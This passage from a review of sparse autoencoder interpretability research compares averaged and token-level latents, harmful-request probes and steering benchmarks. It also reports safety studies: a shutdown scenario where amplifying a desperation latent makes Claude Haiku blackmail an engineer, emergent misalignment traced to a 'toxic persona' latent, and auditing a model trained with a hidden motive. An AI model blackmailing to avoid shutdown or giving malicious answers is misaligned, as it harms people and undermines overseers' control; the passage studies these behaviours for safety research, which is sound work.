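For a broader comparison, Der and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarise each of 2,000 turns in 24 fields, such as topic, tone, intended audience and how certain the claims sound. Sonnet then saw two lists of labels, each for the active latents from a different SAE, and chose the one that described the turn more completely. It chose the averaged latents' list in 87.9% of the comparisons that included one. Some of those comparisons were with weak lists, and against the strongest token-level list the rate was 79.7%.

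The order reversed when Sonnet had to use the labels to pick the right turn from ten candidates. It picked correctly 95.0% of the time with the best token-level list and 73.9% of the time with the averaged one. A text is easiest to recognise by its unusual words, and averaging removes them.

The judge, Sonnet, preferred the averaged latents, but it chose almost at random when the researchers supplied the beginning of its answer, a common way to get output in a fixed format. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, preferred the averaged latents either way. A bigger problem is that the researchers gave the labelling model whole turns for the averaged latents but marked tokens for the others. The averaged latents were therefore likely to get labels that sound like descriptions of a turn, regardless of what activates them.

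An SAE trained on averages also can't reconstruct the activations of single tokens, so one can't use it to find out what a particular word contributed. Its error on single activations was 1.80, compared with 0.16 for the token-level SAE, on a scale where always outputting zero gives an error of 1.

A "nested" SAE avoids most of this problem. Half of its latents must reconstruct the turn's average activation on their own, and the full set must reconstruct each token's activation. Its error was 0.12 on averages, close to the purely averaged SAE's 0.10, and 0.17 on single tokens. When Der and colleagues ran it on one token at a time in the puzzle example, it also had a latent labelled as wrong answers to puzzles, so whatever that latent detects must already be present in single activations. But the nested SAE lacked the averaged SAE's advantage with the judge, and its lists lost to the token-level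 ones more often than not.

### Predicting the neighbouring passage

An SAE that rebuilds averages still benefits from reproducing any words that recur in the passage. In *Beyond Token Scale* (September 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore also changed what the SAE has to predict. They took pairs of neighbouring passages from the same document, each 32 to 512 tokens long, and ran Qwen3.5-9B-Base on each passage separately so that neither could influence the other's activations. If a and b are the average activations of the two passages and f is the SAE, their two main designs minimise

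Mean-Chunk: ‖f(a) − a‖²

Cross-Chunk: ½‖f(a) − b‖² + ½‖f(b) − a‖²

A word that occurs only in the first passage is of little use to Cross-Chunk unless it helps predict the second. The first passage's subject, writing style and file format all help predict the second. A third design, Joint-Chunk, combines the two targets.

Given one passage's average, an ordinary network with no limit on sparsity could explain 68% of the variance in a neighbouring passage's average. Much of the variation between averages therefore seems to reflect the document as a whole.

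Wang and colleagues compared these designs with a token-level BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE. All of them had 65,536 latents and an L0 of about 128, and were trained on the same billion tokens of text.

### Counting abstract latents

The hand-picked latents from Claude 3 Sonnet could not show how common abstract latents are. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary and had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judge them. For each latent, it saw ten passages from different documents on which the latent fired strongly, without knowing which SAE the latent came from. It then chose one of three verdicts:

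| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| No rule | No reusable rule covers at least six of the ten passages |
| Surface | A single rule about form explains at least eight |
| Concept | One meaning or function is the best explanation for at least six |

A latent passed if the verdict was "concept" and no surface rule was enough to explain the pattern. In the token-level BatchTopK SAE, 172 latents (17.2%) passed, compared with 348 (34.8%) in Mean-Chunk. The Temporal SAE, at 16.8%, did no better than the token-level BatchTopK SAE.

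A difference this large is very unlikely to come from the random draw. Dead latents don't explain the low first figure either, though any in the sample would have counted as failures. Fewer than 0.025% of the latents, at most about 16 in the whole dictionary, had not activated over the previous ten million tokens, so a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none.

Latents that are alive but very rarely active might have lowered the figure, if they had too few strongly activating passages to judge. By Wang and colleagues' measure, the token-level SAE's activity is as concentrated as if fewer than one in 15 latents shared all of it equally. The count therefore gives little information about what share of the SAE's *activity* is abstract.

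The 82.8% of latents that failed include both surface latents and those for which the judge found no rule. Some may have failed because of the test. The judge's instructions don't mention any marking of the token on which a latent fires, so a latent that responds to a meaning at one point in a passage, like Claude 3 Sonnet's latent for errors in code, could look as if it had no rule. The instructions also count named entities as surface rules, so the Golden Gate Bridge latent might fail if all ten passages were in English.

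The test is lenient in other ways. It uses only passages on which the latent fires, so it can't show whether the latent misses other wordings of the concept or responds to misleading cues. The comparison between SAEs is more informative than either percentage, although a test based on whole passages probably favours latents trained on whole passages.

### Passages with few words in common

A latent that follows meaning should help match passages that express related content in different words. Wang and colleagues gave each SAE a passage and 749 candidates of equal length, one of which came from the same document. At most 10% of the distinct words in the passage and its match appeared in both. The researchers ranked the candidates by how similar their latents were to those of the first passage, averaging over tokens for the token-level SAEs.

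Cross-Chunk put the right passage among its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the better of the two token-level designs, and 0.7% for guessing. In one example about volcanic activity, the two passages shared no content words.

Matching passages by their token-level latents finds the right partner 64.1% of the time, so these latents must carry a lot of information about a passage's subject or style. This is evidence against the view that they contain little besides words. The 13-point gap is also less impressive than it looks, because Cross-Chunk was trained to predict a passage from the same document.

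The difference was smaller on a test less similar to that training task. For 2,048 scientific papers, Wang and colleagues measured what share of each paper's ten nearest neighbours came from the same field. The share was 70.6% for Cross-Chunk, 66.7% for the token-level BatchTopK SAE and 66.6% for Mean-Chunk. Having twice as many abstract latents therefore did not help Mean-Chunk group papers by field.

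### Backtracking without "wait"

Wang and colleagues also ran a version of the cue-word test on five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. For each kind, they chose one latent per SAE using AI-written examples and set its threshold using ordinary text. They then tested the latents on two sets of passages, one rewritten to remove the cue words but keep the reasoning, and the other rewritten to do the reverse.

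When the cue words were absent, Mean-Chunk's backtracking latent detected 66% of the passages with backtracking, while the latents from both token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

The test was harder for the token-level SAEs because the rewriting targeted the words on which their latents had fired, and nobody did the same for the phrases that most activated the averaged latent. Selecting the latent that best separated the original examples from other text may also have disadvantaged the token-level SAEs, since this could pick a latent for cue words even if the dictionary also had a weaker one for backtracking. Wang and colleagues defend the design by pointing out that people searching real text for reasoning will often meet passages without such words.

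Results for all five kinds of reasoning are less dramatic. The overall score averages how often the latents fire on reasoning without cue words and how often they stay inactive on cue words without reasoning. A latent that never fires would score 50%.

| SAE | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Temporal | 25.9% |
| BatchTopK, token-level | 46.6% |
| Joint-Chunk, three versions | 59.2–64.0% |

The Temporal SAE scored so low because its latents fired 48 percentage points more often on cue words without reasoning than on reasoning without cue words. Joint-Chunk's latents responded more to the reasoning, but not very reliably.

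An average also loses the order of the steps, which matters for backtracking. The SAE in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* preserves this order by encoding each step together with the steps before it, so the latents can describe what the new step adds.

### Was the information already there?

Activations may contain abstract information that token-level SAEs describe mainly by its surface features. Within each study, the compared SAEs used the same language model and text collection, so the differences must come from how the researchers trained and applied them.

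But an average can contain information that no single activation does. Suppose a passage includes "oven", "flour" and "whisk", and the model represents each only as a word. The average contains a little of each word's direction, and an SAE could learn a latent for the sum of the three. This latent would fire on recipes with different wording, and a judge would reasonably label it "cooking", although the model never represented cooking itself.

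This is roughly how a topic model works. Topic models, an older statistical method, describe each document as a mixture of themes, each with its own typical words. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, minimising the basic SAE loss on document vectors is equivalent to fitting a topic model. They conclude that we should think of latents as themes, not as directions for steering.

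The latents worked well as themes in Girrbach and Akata's experiments. The researchers merged the latents into 50 topics, then gave a language model five typical words from one topic and one word from another. The model identified the word that didn't belong 54% of the time, compared with 45% for the best of the older methods and 17% for guessing. But the proof doesn't imply that every latent is a topic. Document vectors also contain sentiment and style, as Girrbach and Akata acknowledge, and backtracking is not a topic either.

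A control using a language model with random weights would help to separate vocabulary from learned meaning. Its average activations would still reveal which words a passage contains and probably also its subject. Neither Der and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report results for such a control, so it is unclear how much of the 34.8% depends on anything the trained model learned.

Another objection is that the model doesn't compute with these averages. Der and colleagues tested this with attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each latent influences later latents and the output. They then changed the activations and checked whether the effects matched the estimates. The match was weaker for averaged latents than for token-level ones, and averaged latents left more of the model's computation unexplained. The nested SAE explained the most. Its latents are also computed from single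 tokens, so the cooking example doesn't apply to them. The nested design is therefore the best evidence that some passage-level information is in the activations, though this evidence is much more limited than the evidence for averaged SAEs.

The other half of the inference, that token-level SAEs describe this information mainly by its surface, is too strong. Even at 17.2%, the token-level dictionary would contain about 11,000 latents that pass the count. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a token-level SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to search for texts by properties such as tone or reasoning style. They represented each text by the highest value each latent reached in it. When they searched for text from a model stuck in a repetitive loop, a standard text-embedding model returned a text *about* loops. The SAE returned one that kept repeating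 the same French phrase, which a list of trigger words could not have found.

Der and colleagues' token-level SAE had latents that describe whole passages too. They compared the answers a model gave when told to flatter the user and when told to be honest. The token-level latents that differed most included one for encouraging and supportive phrases, while the averaged latents that differed most included ones for compliments and for enthusiastic agreement. They did not measure which SAE's list was better.

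Even with averaging, most latents were also not counted as abstract, including 652 of Mean-Chunk's 1,000. Some may have failed because the judge's rules were strict, or because formatting and stock phrases survive in the average. Others may have failed for reasons unrelated to tokens, since optimizing for sparsity favors letting a specific latent absorb a general one, or merging concepts that usually occur together, whether or not the inputs are averages.

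## Whether the latents help to detect, steer and discover

Practical tasks test the meaning of latents in a way that labels cannot. If a latent represents a concept, it should detect that concept in text unlike the text researchers used to find it, and changing the latent should change what the model writes. Most of these tests also compare SAEs with simpler methods. If a simpler method does better, an SAE may be the wrong choice for that task, but its latents can still be meaningful.

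### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether latents could detect when a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts were harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. They used another 3,850 prompts, mostly from other collections, as unfamiliar test data.

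The researchers made surface cues unreliable in two ways. They added jailbreaks (texts meant to get round a model's safety training) to harmful requests, and they put harmful text inside harmless tasks. For example, a prompt in the training data might ask how many words a harmful request contains, while one in the unfamiliar data might ask for synonyms of the request's key words. A detector that responded only to violent or criminal vocabulary would raise false alarms on these prompts.

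The score is the AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent in the public SAE could fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 latents was nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap, and the best single latent then came close to the probe in some settings.

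Smith and colleagues had instead expected a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents to perform better on new prompts, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training prompts.

A little algebra separates two possible causes. Write the activation as x = Dz + b + e, where e is whatever the SAE's reconstruction misses. A linear probe with weights w then computes

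w · x = Σᵢ (w · dᵢ)zᵢ + w · b + w · e

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of latent i. The probe can draw on every active latent and also on e, while the sparse classifier has only its 20 latents. To measure the cost of losing e, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructions. Its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. So the public SAE discarded information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts, and even a classifier with access to all the latents would have had trouble getting it back.

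The experiment doesn't show why a few latents didn't suffice. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, which depends partly on the judgment of the people who labelled the data. In that case even a perfect dictionary would need many latents. Or the concept may be a simple combination of others, such as danger and violence, that the SAE has distorted or missed. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes, but only the second explanation would count against the latents themselves.

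The SAE also helped the researchers fix the linear probe's training data. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so any classifier could have used punctuation to get the right answer. The researchers removed this and similar differences before training the probe.

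### A comparison on 113 datasets

A single task could be a bad fit for SAEs, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses 113 yes-or-no tasks. These include deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on the front page, and whether one statement follows from another. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

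The classifiers used the activation at the last token of each text, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. Kantamneni and colleagues used five baselines: logistic regression (a linear probe), regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For the SAE classifiers, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, then fitted a logistic regression to them.

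The researchers tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the five baselines would improve results. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and measured its performance on test data. An SAE classifier was picked on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly when SAEs were among the options. The SAE classifier sometimes scored best on validation data but not on test data.

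These tasks had up to 1,024 training examples, which may have made them too easy for an SAE's advantages to appear. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with as few as two examples, with very uneven numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, and with up to half of the labels flipped. On average the SAEs didn't help in any of these conditions.

For eight tasks, they also changed the test data, for example by translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression usually performed better than the SAE classifier on the changed data, as it had with harmful intent.

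One of the eight tasks is to detect whether a sentence mentions a living room. The SAE classifier used eight latents, including one labelled "mentions of living rooms" and another labelled "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Keeping only the latent that OpenAI's o1 model judged most relevant raised the AUROC on the changed data by 0.024, and by 0.052 on a second task. In these two cases, part of the problem was that training had added irrelevant latents to a relevant one. A third task, identifying politicians, seemed to need all eight latents.

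The study also found a latent that predicts whether a sentence is grammatical about as accurately as the labels in a standard dataset, which contain many errors. Grammaticality depends on how the words fit together, so a latent that only detected particular words would not predict it this well.

Comparing latents with probes tests how useful the latents are, but gives little evidence about whether they are semantic. Suppose that a latent for cooking has an AUROC of 0.93 and a linear probe for cooking has 0.98 (these numbers are invented). The probe is better for finding recipes, since it was trained on labelled examples for that task. But 0.93 is still far above chance, and the SAE learned the latent without any labels for cooking.

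The results on unfamiliar data are more damaging. If latents were the model's own concepts, a classifier built from them should rely less on the quirks of one dataset. Researchers made this prediction hoping it would succeed, but it failed in both studies.

### Steering and AxBench

The best-known comparison of steering methods is AxBench, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025. For each of 500 concepts, the model has to answer an unrelated request while bringing in the concept, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge when a user asks where to go today. A second language model judges whether the answer is fluent, responds to the request and includes the concept. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

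AxBench found that SAE latents were among the weakest options. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame this partly on which latents were chosen. The table gives AxBench's results for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, followed by those from Arad et al.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
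| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering direction | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latent, Arad and colleagues, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The fifth row shows the simple subtraction method that was tested on Claude 3 Sonnet with only one or two examples of each concept. With more examples in AxBench, it beat the SAE latents clearly at layer 20 and narrowly at layer 31.

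The filter keeps latents that promote the words one would expect. Arad and colleagues first apply the "logit lens", which multiplies a latent's decoder vector by the model's output weights to see which words it favours directly. They keep the top 20. They then give the model the neutral opening "In my experience,", amplify the latent strongly, and look at whichever of the 20 words now ranks highest. With r for that word's rank, p for its probability and V for the size of the vocabulary, they calculate

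(1 − r/V) × p

The output score is how much the amplification increases this quantity. Because V is huge, the first factor is close to 1 for any word near the top, so the score is nearly a probability.

An input score measures the trigger instead. It is the share of the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly that also appear among its 20 favoured words. Two latents in Gemma 2 illustrate the difference:

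| | Latent at layer 8 | Latent at layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured words | Variants of "primary" | Variants of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Result of steering | No useful effect, then "school school school" | A girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess |

The first latent fires on "primary". Amplifying it makes the model continue as though that were the previous word, which is why "school" appears. The second latent presumably fires where a hair word is about to come. Its strongest activations are never on hair words themselves.

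Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores, and in the last third the pattern reversed. Few latents scored high on both. A researcher who picks a latent by reading the text it fires on will therefore often pick one that steers badly.

But filtering explains only part of the reported two- to threefold improvement. At layer 31, the score rises from 0.140 to 0.387 without filtering, so most of the gain comes from other differences in how the two teams steered. Filtering adds only 0.083 at that layer, but at layer 20 it raises the score from 0.293 to 0.546. The filtered averages also seem to include only concepts whose latents passed the filter, while AxBench scored the other methods on every concept.

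The output score is also biased towards one kind of latent, because a latent passes only if it immediately makes a single word very likely. A latent for "hair" can do this more easily than one for flattery, which has no characteristic next word. A latent that promotes a single word is as local on the output side as a word detector is on the input side. The filter is good at finding causally relevant latents, but it doesn't select for abstract ones.

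A common way to choose latents for steering is to take those whose activations correlate best with the desired behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that these were not the most effective choice, and looked for good latents near them. Latents that pointed in a similar direction to a linear probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. The paper connects this with feature splitting, since steering a concept that is divided among several latents may require all of them.

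### Why a latent's trigger and its effect can differ

A latent's encoder vector determines what activates it, and its decoder vector determines its effect, but the SAE's loss doesn't require the two to have the same meaning. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare each vector with the language model's weights, without running any text through the model. They multiply the encoder vector by the input vectors of all words to see which words should activate the latent, and the decoder vector by the output weights to see which words the latent should promote.

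A latent counts as semantic if its top words form a coherent cluster, such as "freezer", "ice" and "coldest". In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the first layers promoted a coherent cluster of words, but more than half did in the final layer. Coherent clusters of trigger words were very common in the first layers and had nearly disappeared a third of the way through the model. Gemma 2 uses the same word vectors for input and output, so the two measures give similar results and the pattern is harder to see.

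On average, about a quarter of Gemma 2's latents passed this test. That share means little by itself, because Liu and Deng set each cutoff so that half the latents at one chosen layer would pass it. The test also counts "http" and "HTTPS" as a coherent cluster, so a latent can pass if it has a clear relation to words, even if it isn't abstract.

To check the predictions, Liu and Deng set latents to zero on text where those latents fire. For latents with a coherent cluster, this changed the model's score for the top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Comparable latents without a cluster had median effects of 0.02 to 0.13. Part of this difference comes from how the latents were selected, because removing a vector that points toward a word should lower that word's score. But the test confirms that the predictions from the weights still hold after the remaining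 layers.

A latent can also act without promoting any word. In attention, the model compares each token's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of earlier tokens to determine how much information to take from each. A decoder vector can alter a token's query, which changes which earlier tokens it receives information from, or its key, which changes how much it influences later tokens. Liu and Deng found that latents take part in attention most in the middle layers. Arad and colleagues found low input and output scores in those layers, so many middle-layer latents may act by directing attention. The Golden Gate Bridge latent also came from a middle layer and steered Sonnet very effectively.

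A latent can also affect the output through later latents. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic described two latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces what the model's MLP layers compute. Both latents fire on the word "green", promote words for green and are in similar layers. Both are also active when a user asks for the colour of grass, but turning down the first doesn't change the answer, while turning down the second changes it from "Green" to "Red".

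The difference between the two latents became clear when the researchers looked at which later latents each one influences. They weighted each connection by how often the latents it joins are active together, so that rarely used connections count for less. The first latent influences others that complete colour codes, while the second influences latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green". This suggested that the first latent should matter when the model is asked for a colour code. When the researchers asked for the code for green and turned that latent down, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

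A label such as "the colour green" fits both latents, but it can't be used to predict the effect of either. To test how much connections help with that prediction, the Anthropic researchers put together ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it was given only text on which the latents fire. Adding the words they promote improved the score slightly, to 0.446, while adding their connections instead improved it to 0.381. With all three, the score was 0.355.

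There are only a few groups, and the researchers chose latents that look alike, so 0.457 understates how informative triggers usually are. But even the best score is poor. Opus often couldn't tell which latent would matter, even with all the information it had.

The same team looked at latents for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Haiku normally recognises the situation as a test and refuses to blackmail the engineer. Amplifying one of the latents made it resort to blackmail, but amplifying the others did not. That latent led to others about acting on desperation, while the rest led to latents about discussing it. All the desperation latents fired on text that looked much the same.

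### Persona latents

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found similar latents in models that had become broadly misaligned. Earlier work had shown that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with deliberate security flaws, also gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The OpenAI researchers reproduced this with other kinds of narrow training, such as bad advice in a single subject, and used an SAE to find what had changed inside the model.

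The researchers ran the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and looked for the latents whose activity rose most. They then steered the model with these latents to see which affected its answers. The latent with the strongest effect was one they call the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary training text, it fires most strongly on the words of morally questionable characters.

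Amplifying this latent made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models made such answers less frequent, which is evidence that the latent affects this behaviour. Researchers could also use its activity to predict whether a fine-tuned model would be misaligned.

This is good evidence on several of the claims. Villains in fiction don't share a vocabulary with bad medical advice, so word detection is a poor explanation of why the same latent is active in both. The interventions support the claim that the latent affects the model's behaviour, although steering can push a latent beyond its normal range. The latent's connection to fictional characters also suggests that the behaviour may come from fine-tuning strengthening a kind of character the model had already learned from its training text.

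The difference between the two models' average activations might have steered them just as well, but it would not have come with examples. The SAE broke the change into parts that the researchers could look up in ordinary text, without anyone having specified villains as a concept to find. Like the showcased latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, though, this latent may not be typical.

Latents for milder personas can have similar effects. Anthropic describes latents related to preschool children in a Claude Haiku model. When a user asks its age, Haiku normally replies that it is an AI, but it says that it is five years old when one of these latents is amplified to three times its strength. Another latent in the same study, for problems that "cannot easily be solved", contributes to the child persona's failure to answer. This latent is also active when the model plays a graduate student and does answer,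 so it isn't enough by itself to prevent an answer.

### Known and unknown concepts

In their position paper, Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results concern detection and steering, where the researcher starts with a concept and wants to act on it, while the positive results concern discovery, where the researcher starts with a question and wants to find the concepts that answer it. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept that somebody has already thought of, whereas an SAE supplies a long list of candidate concepts.

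They also think the failures at the first job are unsurprising. A reconstruction can't contain more information about a token than the activation it came from, so a classifier trained on the activation starts with an advantage. Companies also train chatbots to follow instructions, so it is hard to steer a model toward a concept more effectively than by asking for it in the prompt.

One of their examples of discovery comes from Movva and colleagues, who looked for concepts that predict how much attention a news headline gets, or which party a speaker in the US Congress belongs to. One latent fires on speeches that criticise Congress for inaction. The passages include a complaint that "doing nothing" is the worst option and another that a bill contains no action at all. In a second example, from Anthropic's work on Claude, a latent fires on mentions of the Byzantine Empire, including the phrase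 "Eastern Roman Empire" and its equivalents in French and Spanish, so it doesn't depend on the word "Byzantine".

Discovery is an easier test to pass than detection. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that criticism of inaction predicts a speaker's party, the researcher can have people or a language model mark the speeches that contain such criticism, then check the prediction on new speeches without using the SAE. The finding can hold up even if the latent misses half of the speeches that contain such criticism or fires on some that don't. So these successes are evidence that many latents are readable and that together they cover a wide range of concepts. They provide much less evidence that any one latent is accurate, or that the language model uses the concept. Showing that the model uses it still requires interventions like those on the persona latent.

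Researchers can sometimes make the same discoveries with simpler methods. Smith and colleagues needed an SAE to notice the question marks, but Kantamneni and colleagues found comparable flaws in their datasets by looking at the text that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-dataset study, reports that SAEs repeatedly gave promising results, only to lose their advantage once the researchers found a strong enough alternative.

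Peng and colleagues don't claim that the division is strict, and they cite Arad and colleagues as a sign that SAEs may become competitive on known concepts. The persona latent belongs on both sides of the division, because OpenAI's researchers discovered it without knowing what they would find and then used it for steering and detection.

### Where the laboratories stand

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs lower priority after its experiments on harmful intent. Smith and colleagues write that their own results alone would not have justified this, but that several other groups had found similar problems with probing, steering and removing knowledge. They suspect that the field has invested too much in SAEs, though they expect SAEs to remain helpful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

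By December 2025 the change had become a general strategy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and other members of the team, describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward problems whose solutions they can test on current models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports this move by citing Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet detects when it is being evaluated, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

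Anthropic still uses dictionaries, as its work on green and desperation shows, but it has also developed alternatives. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) replaces the list of latents with prose. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. A written explanation can express relations between concepts that a dictionary might have no latent for, such as a suspicion that somebody has constructed a scenario as a test.

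Anthropic compared the tools on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. An automated or human investigator could use the written explanations to try to work out the motive without seeing the training data behind it.

It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools, which apparently included SAEs.

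The explanations can also be false. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. False claims about the text are easy to catch, but those about the model's reasoning are much harder. The method shares this weakness with SAEs because training for both rewards good reconstructions rather than true descriptions. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains, whereas an SAE needs only a matrix multiplication to find its active latents.

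The Jacobian lens, another of Anthropic's newer tools, reads out the concepts in a middle layer using a single linear map instead of a dictionary. Anthropic released an improved version in October 2026.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a broader change at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks, which it pursued by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include that recent cases of misbehaviour need investigation and that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These reasons explain the urgency but don't imply that the components were meaningless.

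Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, has questioned whether researchers need such components at all. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reported that individual neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an older image model had seemed interpretable, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the 99% to 100% figure comes from image models. By contrast, neurons scored poorly in Anthropic's 2023 study, but that study used a tiny language model, and larger networks may be easier to interpret.
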